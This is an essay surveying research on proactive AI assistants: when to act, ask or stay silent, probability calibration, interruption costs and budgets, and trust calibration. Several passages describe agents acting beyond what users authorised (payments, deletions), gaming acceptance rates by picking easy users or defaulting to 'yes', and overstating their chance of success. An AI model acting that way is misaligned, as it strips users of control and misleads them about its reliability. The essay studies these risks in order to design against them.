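Real base rates are hard to measure. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and divided it into 28,528 events according to when people switched programs. About 25% of the events involved a language model. This roughly indicates how often the participants looked for AI help, but someone who opens a chatbot doesn't necessarily want unprompted help. The figure also depends on how the researchers divided the recordings into events. If software checks the screen every few seconds, help will be welcome at a much smaller share of its checks.

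Designers can easily build the wrong base rate into a system. Half of LookOut's first training messages were relevant to scheduling, which is probably a higher share than in most inboxes. A classifier trained this way will tend to overestimate how often people want help unless its designers correct for the difference. LookOut could reduce this problem by continuing to learn from the user's own email.

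### Agents that send, pay or delete

Deleting the wrong folder or paying a fraudulent invoice could do far more harm than adding an unwanted meeting to a calendar. Suppose the value of an unwanted action in the example falls from 0.1 to −9. (This is outside Horvitz's scale, but rescaling all the values to fit between 0 and 1 would leave the thresholds unchanged.) The expected utility of acting is now −9 + 10p, and the act threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

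The threshold is so high because acting without asking improves the outcome by only 0.2 over asking if the user wants the action, but worsens it by 9.6 if they don't. The agent would have to be right about 48 times for every mistake to break even. If users want the action in only 2% of cases, even a trigger that caught 90% of those cases could fire in no more than about one in 2,600 of the others.

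The ask threshold remains at 0.29 because a question does no more harm than before. The agent should now ask across a much wider range of probabilities, from 0.29 to 0.98. This supports the approval requests that current products use before sending and paying, provided that people read them. If the agent works overnight and can't reach the user, it has to choose between acting and staying silent. The act threshold then drops from 0.98 to 0.93, so being unable to ask justifies only slightly more risk.

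Designers can also make the action less harmful. Moving a file to a recoverable folder is much safer than erasing it, and drafting an email is safer than sending it. An unwanted draft might be worth 0.5 on the invented scale, so the agent could write a draft at a much lower probability than it would need to send the email. LookOut did something similar by leaving the final save to the user.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that extends Horvitz's approach to LLM agents, argues that permission should not be part of this calculation. In Horvitz's model, a sufficiently confident agent may always act. The survey instead proposes a separate record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and rules out any external action the record doesn't cover. Only a verified decision by the user can change this record, so the agent can't infer permission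 from the user accepting its last five suggestions. The survey also proposes separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making irreversible commitments.

A fixed rule against acting without authorisation seems right for sending, paying and deleting. The values in the example are guesses, and a small error in them or in the estimated probability could allow a terrible mistake. A rule against unauthorised payments will sometimes be inconvenient, but it doesn't depend on the agent correctly estimating that it is 98% likely to be right.

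### Who sets the values

The formulas don't determine how bad an interruption is. In LookOut, the designers chose default values and users could change them, but most people would struggle to say whether an unwanted question should be rated 0.6 or 0.5. Moving a slider or choosing the thresholds directly is easier. Horvitz points out that choosing a threshold still implies a judgment about harms and benefits, even if nobody writes it down.

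Companies may also choose values for the formula that suit themselves. If they set a high penalty for missed chances to help, it will recommend frequent interruptions. In their survey, Tang and colleagues warn against automatically maximising acceptance or engagement, since an assistant can get a high acceptance rate by choosing easy users or making "yes" the default. They want the calculation to count benefits that users endorse.

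The value of asking can at least be simplified. In the worked example, both values for asking equal the best possible outcome minus 0.2 for the bother of answering. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide when an LLM agent should ask about a task. If someone says "book a flight to London", the agent lists what they might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. It then calculates how much the possible answers to a question would improve its final choice, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of the question. Under this method, a question has no value if its answer couldn't change what the agent does, however uncertain the agent is.

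Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternatives, including hand-tuned confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 conditions. In one condition that combined animal guessing with medical diagnosis, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. The experimenters made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess and set the penalty for asking a question. The results show that an agent can use such values sensibly once somebody has supplied them, but not what the values should be for a real person's inbox.

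The costs of missed help and false alarms can also change during a task. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a cost-based threshold in *PRISM* but acknowledge that their fixed costs are unrealistic. Missing a chance to help matters more as a deadline approaches, and a false alarm matters less when the user is visibly stuck.

### Whether the probabilities are reliable

A threshold of 0.71 is useful only if the software's probabilities are reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual standard, calibration, which requires that 70% of the predictions a system makes with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level.

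LLM agents often overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate how likely they were to complete tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that all three methods it tested for getting confidence scores from agents produced scores that were too high. The scores still helped rank cases by likelihood of success, but the paper concludes that they need correcting before anyone treats them as probabilities. Both papers studied whether agents could predict their own success. Predicting what a user wants is a different problem, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be easier.

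Fu and colleagues tested the effect on thresholds directly, using 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and doing everyday tasks. Language models estimated when help was needed and likely to be accepted. The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of offers that were right) and recall (the share of moments for help that the system caught). With a model's raw probabilities, a threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7. A threshold calculated from the penalties for wrong offers and missed moments scored only 46.8, because it missed more than 60% of the moments when the system should have helped. A third threshold, which also varied with the estimated need for help, scored 70.3.

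The more principled thresholds did worse because they relied on inaccurate estimates. Fu and colleagues trained the model to estimate separately whether the user needed help and whether they would accept it. The system scored 85.1 with this training, and the full system, which added a final calibration step, scored 86.6, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the training. Using both estimates also reduced false alarms. With only the acceptance estimate, 62.5% of the system's offers were false alarms, compared with 22.9% for the full system.

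Bad calibration is most dangerous with destructive actions. In the example with a value of −9, suppose an agent reports a probability of 0.98 but is right only 90% of the time. Then the expected utility of acting is 0, compared with 0.35 for silence and 0.78 for asking. This problem is also hard to detect in advance. A calibration test needs many cases near the top of the scale, because 20 correct actions in a row would not be surprising from an agent that is right 90% of the time.

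### Costs over a day

Horvitz's calculation covers one decision at a time, but an always-on assistant makes many. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop demonstration that by default checks for a chance to help every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. Suppose users want help at 2% of those checks, and a trigger catches 90% of them while firing on only 4% of the rest. About 31% of its firings would be wanted, just above the ask threshold in the worked example. The assistant would ask almost 14 questions an hour, and the user would welcome about four of them. Every question meets the formula's threshold, but few people would keep such an assistant switched on.

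One way to deal with this is to assign a lower value to each extra question. If the value of an unwanted question falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the ask threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.44 and the act threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.60. An assistant whose user is tired of questions should therefore act without permission more readily. That may be fine for calendar entries, but the act threshold for the destructive action stays at about 0.98, so the agent should still ask even if the user is sick of being asked. Tang and colleagues' survey puts limits on total interruption and questioning over time, which is similar to giving the assistant an interruption budget.

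In the simple model, silence means that the user doesn't get help, but real software can wait a minute and offer help when it has better evidence or the user has finished a sentence. This makes silence more valuable than the example suggests. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) analysed 70 occasions when a hidden person playing the part of a proactive assistant stepped in. When people didn't take up the help, the kind of help was often familiar enough, but it came at the wrong time, was unwelcome, or should have been a question or left unsaid.

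An assistant may also have to choose between several messages at once. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines an assistant that notices a critical warning at work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning should probably come first, but if the family messages were about an injured child, they should take priority and the assistant might send the warning to a colleague. An assistant that judged each message against a separate threshold could deliver all three at once. Ferreira proposes a framework for deciding whether to act, ask, monitor, defer or refrain, but the paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

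Assistants also have trouble learning from the times they stay silent. A rejected offer gives the software some evidence that the offer was wrong, but when it makes no offer, it usually gets no evidence about whether the user would have liked help. An assistant that learns only from the offers it makes may become good at predicting when users will accept, while its failures to help go undetected.

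### Whether the decision needs a language model

Many LLM assistants use one model both to decide whether to help and to write the suggestion. Liu and colleagues tested whether a much smaller program could make that decision. Their controller represents a user's recent activity as a graph, in which each event links to the files, applications, websites and searches it involved. If somebody edits the same script three times, the graph connects all three events to that script. The controller uses these connections to estimate the probability that the user needs help and to identify which items the help should concern. It calls a language model only if that probability is at least 0.5.

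The controller was tested on ProactiveAgent, a benchmark of recorded desktop activity, with 14 language models writing the suggestions and another model judging them. Adding the controller raised F1 for all 14, by an average of 16.7 points. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, rose from 74.4 to 79.9, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 26.1 to 72.1.

Better timing accounts for only a small part of these gains. When Liu and colleagues kept the rest of their system but called the language model at every event, average F1 fell by 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but replaced the list of relevant items with random ones, F1 fell by 8.6 points. The controller seems to have helped mainly by giving the language model information about what the user was working on.

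They also compared nine ways of making the timing decision. The measure was AUC, the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment that needs help than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows some of the results, with the time each decision took on a server:

| Method | AUC | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' controller | 0.738 | 11 ms |
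| Qwen3-0.6B, trained to answer yes or no | 0.668 | 40 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer yes or no | 0.644 | 79 ms |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained to write a suggestion or nothing | 0.505 | 3,927 ms |

The slowest method was barely better than chance. The controller was small enough to run on a laptop, where each decision took 14 ms, so constant checking would take little compute.

The experiment shows fairly convincingly that an assistant doesn't need a language model for this decision, at least on this benchmark. But the language models in the timing comparison were small. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues let each of the 14 models decide when to make a suggestion without the controller, with similar instructions on style. GPT-5.4 scored 2.8 points lower than it did with the controller, while the average drop was 12.7 points. Stronger models may therefore need less help, although Claude Opus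 4.7 still dropped 6.5 points.

None of these systems solved the problem of false alarms. Even with the controller, the judge rejected between 32% and 49% of suggestions, depending on the language model. The controller's probabilities were also poorly calibrated. They differed from the real frequencies by about 34 percentage points on average, and a standard correction reduced this only to 23. One likely reason is that 88% of the original training examples called for a suggestion, while the judge marked help as necessary at only about 34% of the test events.

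The benchmark also makes silence less important than it would be in daily life. Only about 14% of its test events ruled out every suggestion, and the controller fired on roughly 80% of events, judging by Liu and colleagues' figures. F1 gives no extra weight to especially annoying or harmful mistakes. An assistant can therefore score well while talking far too much for someone who wants help only 2% of the time.

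## What an interruption costs

The calendar example used an assumed value of 0.6 for an unwanted question. The actual harm depends on what the user is doing when the question arrives, and researchers have tried to measure it in several ways.

### Time, errors and annoyance

Interruption cost is the lost time, errors and annoyance that result when something draws a user away from a task. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey say in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (2005) that interruptions typically cause all three.

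An interruption takes up the user's time while they deal with it and again while they get back to where they were. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of programmers, uses the term "resumption lag" for the delay while a developer rebuilds the context of the work. A question that takes five seconds to answer can therefore delay the work by much more than five seconds.

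Sometimes people never return to the interrupted task. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who were going through their preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxiing instructions and a wind shear warning. The crew didn't resume the checklist afterwards, took off without setting the flaps properly, and crashed.

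According to McFarlane's review of earlier research, interruptions also cause stress when people can't predict or control them, and this stress can hurt performance afterwards. People did better with interruptions in some kinds of work, but worse on complex tasks.

Horvitz lists poor guessing about what users want and poor timing as separate faults of software agents. The crew in Detroit needed to hear from air traffic control, but the call came at a bad moment. Waiting for a better moment helps with poor timing, but an offer to lay out a letter for someone who is writing a poem is wrong whenever it comes.

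A wrong guess matters less as the software becomes more certain of what the user wants, but that certainty doesn't make interrupting at a bad moment less harmful. Suppose the calendar assistant can only ask or stay silent, and the user is concentrating hard enough to make any question worth 0.2 less. The ask threshold then rises from 0.29 to 0.57. If the question is worth 0.5 less, asking is never better than silence, even when the assistant is certain that the user wants the meeting added.

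### Four ways to interrupt

McFarlane, a computer scientist at Lockheed Martin, compared four methods of deciding when an interruption should happen. His example is a person who is steering an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents look out for events that could affect its mission. The table shows how each method works, how he tested it, and a drawback:

| Method | How it works | In the experiment | Drawback |
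|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The agent interrupts at once and insists on a response | The second task covered the screen as soon as it arrived | People are slow to get going again on the original task |
| Negotiated | The agent signals that it has something, and the person decides when or whether to look | A blank task flashed for 0.15 seconds, and a key opened or hid the waiting tasks | Deciding takes some effort |
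| Mediated | A go-between, such as a personal digital assistant, decides when the agent may interrupt | A program held tasks back while the player was busy | Someone has to supervise the go-between |
| Scheduled | Interruptions come at set times | Waiting tasks appeared every 25 seconds | Urgent matters wait for the next slot |

In the experiment, 36 people, mostly engineering students, played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to be saved. The interruptions were small puzzles in which the player matched shapes by colour or by form. A trial lasted four and a half minutes, with 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles, and the game kept running while the puzzles hid it. Everyone tried all four methods after about an hour of practice.

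Negotiated interruption gave the best overall performance. People completed the puzzles slightly sooner with immediate interruption, so McFarlane recommends it only where small delays matter. Mediated and scheduled interruption did not come first on either measure.

This is good evidence for letting people choose when to respond, but weaker evidence against mediation. McFarlane's go-between only counted the jumpers on the screen, and a better one might have improved the results. Players using the negotiated method also had the advantage of being able to leave the puzzles partway through and return to the game, while players using the other methods had to finish every waiting puzzle first.

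Lumiere's small window was close to a negotiated interruption because users could ignore it and keep typing, as they can with the red line under a misspelled word. The Office Assistant's letter tip was closer to an immediate interruption, and McFarlane's result suggests it would have annoyed people less as a quiet signal they could open later.

### Better and worse moments

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the same kind of interruption does less harm at some points in a task than at others. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to note where each step ended. People agreed on 60% to 80% of these breakpoints. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best time to interrupt would be between two steps that most people recognised, and the worst in the middle of a step.

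Sixteen students then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for academic publications. From time to time, a window filled the screen with the opening of a news story, and they had to choose a headline for it. In the editing task, the "best" moment was just after a student finished a correction, and the "worst" was while they were making one. In the video task, the best moment was after they had written the summary but before they saved it, and the worst was while the clip was playing. Some interruptions came at random, and some tasks had none.

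Interruptions at the predicted best moments caused 56% less annoyance than those at the worst moments and 43% less than those at random ones. People also felt less frustrated and less rushed, and they rated the software as more respectful of their work. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. The news stories were unrelated to the tasks, so nearly all of the difference must come from timing.

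Bailey and Konstan (2006) explain that interruptions should be less disruptive between steps, because finishing a task frees mental resources that the next task does not yet require. But it can be hard to tell when someone is between steps, because people often stop to check what they have just done. *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) found that messages delayed people most when they arrived during the evaluation phase of a task. An assistant that interrupts as soon as somebody stops typing may do so during this phase.

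The beginning of a task can also be a bad time to interrupt. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz (2001) found that people were more likely to forget what they were searching for if a message arrived early in the search.

The 2000 study also found that people took longer to deal with messages that were irrelevant to their task, and then took longer to get back to work. A wrong guess therefore wastes the user's attention and makes the interruption more disruptive.

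LookOut had a simpler timing problem, since it only needed to wait until the user had read an email. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. The delay followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with length for short messages, faster for medium ones, and levelling off for long ones. In the data he published for one user, all the delays were about ten seconds or less. LookOut used a standard curve by default, but it could learn a personal one, and users could set a fixed delay instead.

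LookOut had unusually good evidence of when people were ready, because they showed it by clicking. Adamczyk and Bailey had a person watch each participant's screen and trigger the interruptions by hand. Their results show how much good timing helps, but software still has to find the right moments by itself.

### Programming assistants

Programming is convenient for testing this because a code editor records nearly everything the user does. Two experiments with real people have compared proactive assistants built on language models with assistants that wait for a request.

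Pu and colleagues had 18 computer science students write small programs with three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4. One version responded only to requests. A second also offered help and edited code without being asked. A third did the same but showed its own cursor and a note of what it was doing, and let users attach conversations to particular lines of code.

The two proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Users took up the help on 53% of these occasions, ignored it or didn't notice it on 35%, and found it disruptive on 12%. The best triggers were fairly definite actions:

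- After users pasted in several lines of code, they engaged with the assistant 73% of the time.
- After they wrote a comment in the code, they engaged 69% of the time, although some objected that their comments were notes to themselves.
- After they ran the program, they engaged 67% of the time.

Finishing a block of code was a worse trigger, even though it looks like a natural break. Users ignored about half of these messages, many of which only acknowledged the code and asked if the user needed anything else. Inactivity was also a poor trigger. The assistant offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity, on the theory that an idle user has attention to spare, but participants said they were usually thinking hard. Lumiere's designers had allowed for this by treating a pause as only one piece of evidence.

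In Pu and colleagues' study, disruptions were disproportionately common while users were planning, examining or tidying their code. These stages made up about 30% of interactions but had 58% of the disruptions. Debugging had 26% of interactions and only 7% of disruptions. Writing code had more disruptions than any other stage, at 33%, but it also had 38% of interactions.

Users rated the request-only version 1.6 out of 7 for disruption, the plain proactive version 4.6, and the proactive version with a visible cursor 3.8. The difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant, so the cursor may not have helped as much as some participants said. Users spent less time interpreting each response from the proactive versions, about 19 seconds instead of 35. Several felt more efficient, but users didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

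Pu and colleagues counted a disruption when a user turned to look at what the assistant had done, found it unhelpful and interruptive, and dismissed or reversed it. This count doesn't separate bad timing from bad guesses, and it would miss a useful suggestion that broke someone's concentration.

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 65 students and an assistant based on GPT-4o. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The basic version showed up to three one-line suggestions in a side panel when the user had paused and at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or exchange. Users could open or ignore them. Another version could also preview suggested changes in the user's code. The third, "persistent" version waited only five seconds and showed up to five suggestions.

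| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with the chatbot | Users who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

All three versions improved the students' work, but fewer than half of those who used the persistent version wanted it. Students called it "distracting" and "annoying". A company that measured only output would have seen little difference between the persistent version and the one with previews, so an unpopular assistant could pass its tests.

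The experiment doesn't show that frequency alone caused the dislike, because Chen and colleagues also removed some of the guiding instructions from the persistent version, which may have made its suggestions worse. The productivity gains may have come partly from access to the user's code, which the proactive versions could read but the ordinary chatbot couldn't. Some participants preferred the proactive assistant for this reason. A chatbot that could see the code might have produced much of the same gain without interrupting anyone.

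Chen and colleagues' basic assistant also offered help during pauses, yet most people liked it. One likely reason is that its interruptions were negotiated. It showed a line of text in a side panel, which is easy to ignore, unlike an agent that edits the file. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different tasks and models. Students in both also worked on assigned problems for less than two hours, which is too short to show whether they would have tired of the assistant.

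### Sensing when someone needs help

An inactive user may be stuck or thinking, so an assistant needs better evidence than inactivity to tell which. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that estimated mental overload from hesitant mouse movements and finger sweat, which rises with mental arousal. The 32 participants answered general-knowledge questions, and when the estimate passed a threshold, a window offered an explanation from a language model.

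The researchers compared three ways of adjusting this threshold after each question. The first made offers of help more likely after someone answered incorrectly without help, and less likely after someone declined help and answered correctly. The second did the opposite, and the third changed the threshold at random.

| Adjustment | Correct answers | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the user | 62% | 68% |
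| Random | 55% | 44% |
| Reversed | 51% | 39% |

The paper's headline result is that the matched system gained 21 percentage points over a 41% baseline, measured in an opening round before the adaptive help began. The fairer comparison is with random adjustment, which the matched system beat by seven points.

Even this gain may not come from better timing alone. People accepted nearly ten explanations per round of 20 questions from the matched system, compared with about seven from the random one, so they got more help. The matched system also had information that most assistants lack. It knew whether each answer was right, which an assistant watching somebody write a report can't look up, and its estimates took account of how hard each question was.

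### Interruption budgets

A different approach is to limit the number of interruptions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave LLM agents an interruption budget, a maximum number of optional questions per task. Confirmations required by company rules did not count towards the budget.

The users in this study were simulated. A language model played a customer who gave a vague request and revealed details only when asked, and eight other models tried to help with retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks. Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much attention each question demanded:

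cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile it is to ask, from 0 to 10. Another language model assigned both scores. A clear and necessary question might have r = 18 and v = 9, for a cost of 1.2. A confusing question about something the agent could have looked up might have r = 8 and v = 2, for a cost of 2.4.

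The only human participants were two annotators, who read pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and judged which was more tiring. They chose the one with the higher estimated cost 75% of the time. Pointless questions influenced their choices more than long ones did, and the number of words in the questions predicted those choices only slightly better than chance.

Without a budget, the agents asked an average of 2.8 questions per task. The table shows what happened under a budget:

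| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total task score kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is more revealing because it counts only what asking questions adds to the score. Limiting agents to one question gives up half of that benefit. The loss looks small in the total score because agents that asked nothing still earned much of that score.

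Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also adapted Dong and colleagues' method of asking only when the answer is worth the interruption, but here it didn't reduce the cost. A hard limit seems much more reliable than letting the agent decide when to ask.

The same limit on questions won't suit every agent, though. On the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 32 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. Asking too few questions can also be a bigger problem than asking too many. On the shopping tasks, agents with no limit still discovered only 31% of what the customer wanted.

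Zhang and colleagues measure the effort of reading and answering questions, which is only part of the burden of an interruption. Their simulated customers had started the conversation and had no other work to return to. The savings would probably be larger for someone who had to stop writing a report to answer each question, but the study can't show this.

### Remembering what people don't want

An assistant could also save users' attention by remembering their complaints, which the Office Assistant never did. LLM agents can keep records for months, but Li, Chen and colleagues found in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) that the agents often fail to use them.

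Li and colleagues also used simulated users, basing four of them on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and workplaces changed so that the models couldn't recognise them. Each user worked with an agent over 99 sessions set across four months. The users had preferences about 14 aspects of the agent's behaviour, such as how often it should get in touch unprompted and when it should ask before acting. They didn't state these preferences as settings, but they reacted when the agent got them wrong.

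The agent then had to choose the right behaviour in new situations. With no memory it was right 50% of the time, compared with 45% for random guessing. Three systems that searched a store of past conversations did no better than no memory. A plain text file of notes, which the agent read in full each time, raised the figure to 59%.

In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent, and every memory system had stored the objection. When the agent later had to decide how readily to contact this user, only the text file showed it the objection, and agents using the other systems chose to contact the user often. Searches usually returned what the user had been working on but not how they had wanted the agent to behave.

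The text file sometimes led the agent to apply the same preference at work and at home, even when the user wanted something different in each. The agent chose correctly in both settings only 14% of the time, compared with 22% for an agent with no memory.

When Li and colleagues told the agents directly which preference applied, the agents chose correctly at least 96% of the time. This is a good argument for a visible setting like Lumiere's "bother me less" slider, which a user can move once instead of relying on the agent to recall an old complaint at the right moment.

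### When the agent works in the background

In most of these experiments, the assistant and the user work on the same thing at the same time. An agent with its own cloud computer can work without touching the user's screen and has no reason to comment when they pause in their typing, so it should interrupt them less often at the keyboard. But it also gives them briefings to read, questions to answer and finished work to check.

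A morning briefing such as Claude Duet's is a scheduled interruption. People can plan for it, so it is much less stressful than an unexpected one, and they can finish other work before reading it. It still takes time to read, and a long briefing about things that need no decision wastes attention just as an unwanted pop-up does.

Questions are harder to handle because the user has probably been thinking about something else. They have to recall what the agent was doing, answer, and then get back into their own work. The finding that irrelevant messages take longer to deal with suggests that these questions will too.

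An agent can save the user time by asking its questions together. Suppose each question takes 20 seconds to answer and the user then needs a minute to get back to work. Six questions take eight minutes if they arrive separately and three if they arrive together. But the agent may have to stop and wait for an answer, so grouping suits a job due next week better than booking a flight that is selling out.

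Better timing does little to reduce the work of checking results. The programmers in Pu and colleagues' study needed 19 seconds to make sense of a typical proactive response, even though the program was short and open in front of them. Half of them came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it, and some said they understood the code less well as a result. Someone who receives a whole night's work has much more to check and didn't see any of it being done. They may be tempted to skip the checking, just as people may approve an agent's requests without reading them.

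An agent that decides which news is worth passing on is also a go-between of the kind McFarlane tested, and somebody has to supervise it. OpenClaw stays silent after an uneventful check, so a user who hears nothing has to check for themselves whether nothing happened or the agent missed something important.

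## Trust that matches reliability

How closely people should check an agent's work depends on how often the agent gets things wrong. Rereading every line from a nearly perfect agent wastes time, but people who forward an error-prone agent's work unread will eventually pass on its errors. Researchers first studied this problem in autopilots, factory controls and alarms.

### Trust, reliance and liking

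Trust calibration is the match between how much a user relies on a system and how reliable it is. In *Trust in automation*, a research review, Lee and See (2004) define it slightly differently, as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat reliance as the behavior that follows.

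Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation more than it deserves, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have improved their work. Parasuraman and Riley also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a job without considering the people who will work with the result. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

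A person's trust can be about right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to a particular function or moment. If an agent drafts emails almost perfectly but negotiates badly, someone who trusts it "about 80%" on every task has poor specificity and will check too many of its drafts and too few of its deals.

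Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and still do a job by hand because switching the system on takes too long. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds that people sometimes don't realise they can choose between the automated and manual methods. People also sometimes rely on a system they don't trust, as when a tired person approves an agent's draft without believing it is any good. Meta's figures for daily Muse users are therefore evidence of reliance, but only weak evidence of trust.

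Liking is different again. Swartz, for example, liked some of the Office Assistant's animations but kept it switched off. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that an agent's appeal had more to do with its face and voice than with its competence or usefulness. A company that asks customers whether they like its agent may learn little about whether they know when to believe it. (Whether they trust the company with their personal data is yet another question.)

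### Maes's plan for earning trust

Pattie Maes's 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, as summarised in Brandeis University's course notes *Agents*, identifies two problems an interface agent has to solve. The first is competence, or how the agent learns when and how to help. The second is trust, or how to make users comfortable delegating tasks to it. Users can be comfortable with an agent that makes many mistakes, so comfort doesn't guarantee that their trust matches its reliability. But the mechanism Maes's group built could support both comfort and well-calibrated trust.

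Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, argued that giving people a highly capable, autonomous agent from the start was probably a bad idea. They cited Shneiderman's argument that users would feel they had lost control and understanding. Their own agents began with very little knowledge and learned by watching the user. An agent for email or meetings stored each situation it saw and what the user did. In a new situation, it predicted the user's action from what they had done in the five most similar stored situations.

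The agent also calculated its confidence in each prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) / 5

Here n₁ is the number of similar past cases in which the user took the predicted action, and d₁ is the distance to the closest of them, where a smaller distance means a better match. n₂ and d₂ are the corresponding values for similar cases in which the user did something else. If the result is negative, the agent sets it to zero.

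Suppose a meeting invitation resembles five earlier ones. The user accepted four, the closest at a distance of 2, and declined one, at a distance of 6. The agent's confidence that the user will accept is (1 − 0.5/6) × 1, or about 0.92. Now suppose only three earlier invitations were similar enough to count, and the user accepted two and declined one, at the same distances. The agent's confidence would be 0.5. An agent with little experience therefore tends to have low confidence, even when its few examples mostly agree.

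The user set two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold, it took the action without asking. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the agent in the example would accept the first invitation by itself and make a suggestion about the second. Users could set different thresholds for different actions, with a higher "do-it" threshold for anything hard to reverse. They could also ask for a report of what the agent had done by itself. The agent could explain a suggestion by pointing to similar occasions when the user had done the same thing.

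These are early versions of the ask and act thresholds that Horvitz later derived from costs and benefits. Maes left users to judge the costs, and her confidence score measured similarity, not probability, so a score of 0.8 didn't mean the agent would be right 80% of the time. Users would have to learn what a score meant from the agent's record.

Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, tested the idea on an imaginary research group with a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, mostly based on real people, then made up several months of invitations and responses. Seven agents tried to predict the responses. Their first five predictions were essentially random, but mistakes became much rarer with experience. The agents' confidence rose when they were right and mostly stayed low when they were wrong,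 as the thresholds require. The agents also had to schedule two meetings for the whole group. They agreed on a time for both, although the second was less convenient for two people. A manual check found no time that would have suited everyone better.

The results show that the agents could learn consistent habits and recognise when they were unsure, but not how trust develops, because the users were imaginary. Kozierok and Maes planned to give real users graphs of their agents' right and wrong predictions to help them choose thresholds. Maes and Kozierok reported that they had begun testing the calendar agent in their own office, and they expected real people to be less consistent than the imaginary users.

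The method also works only for repetitive tasks. An agent can build up a record on meeting invitations, which come every day, but not on choosing a mortgage. The agents' slow learning was itself a safeguard, because it gave users time to see how the agents made decisions. By 1995 Maes's group had sped this up by letting agents share what they had learned, though in an interview from that year in Elon University's collection of predictions she still insisted that "trust has to be earned, and that always takes time." Sharing doesn't help the user learn about the agent. This problem is much greater with LLM agents, which can do a great deal on the first day, before the user has seen any of their mistakes.

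### How people lose trust

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. According to Parasuraman and Riley, they often occur because designers forget how rare the danger is when they set an alarm's sensitivity, which is also the problem in the calendar example. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore all alarms. It cites Sorkin and Woods, who found that a person with an automated alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low.

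A crash on the Washington subway killed nine people in 2009. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that it happened partly because dispatchers had been ignoring 9,000 alarms a week, or almost one a minute, according to a New York Times report quoted by Barfblog. Nobody could investigate that many, and the dispatchers may have been right that a typical alarm meant nothing, but they had no good way to pick out the one that mattered.

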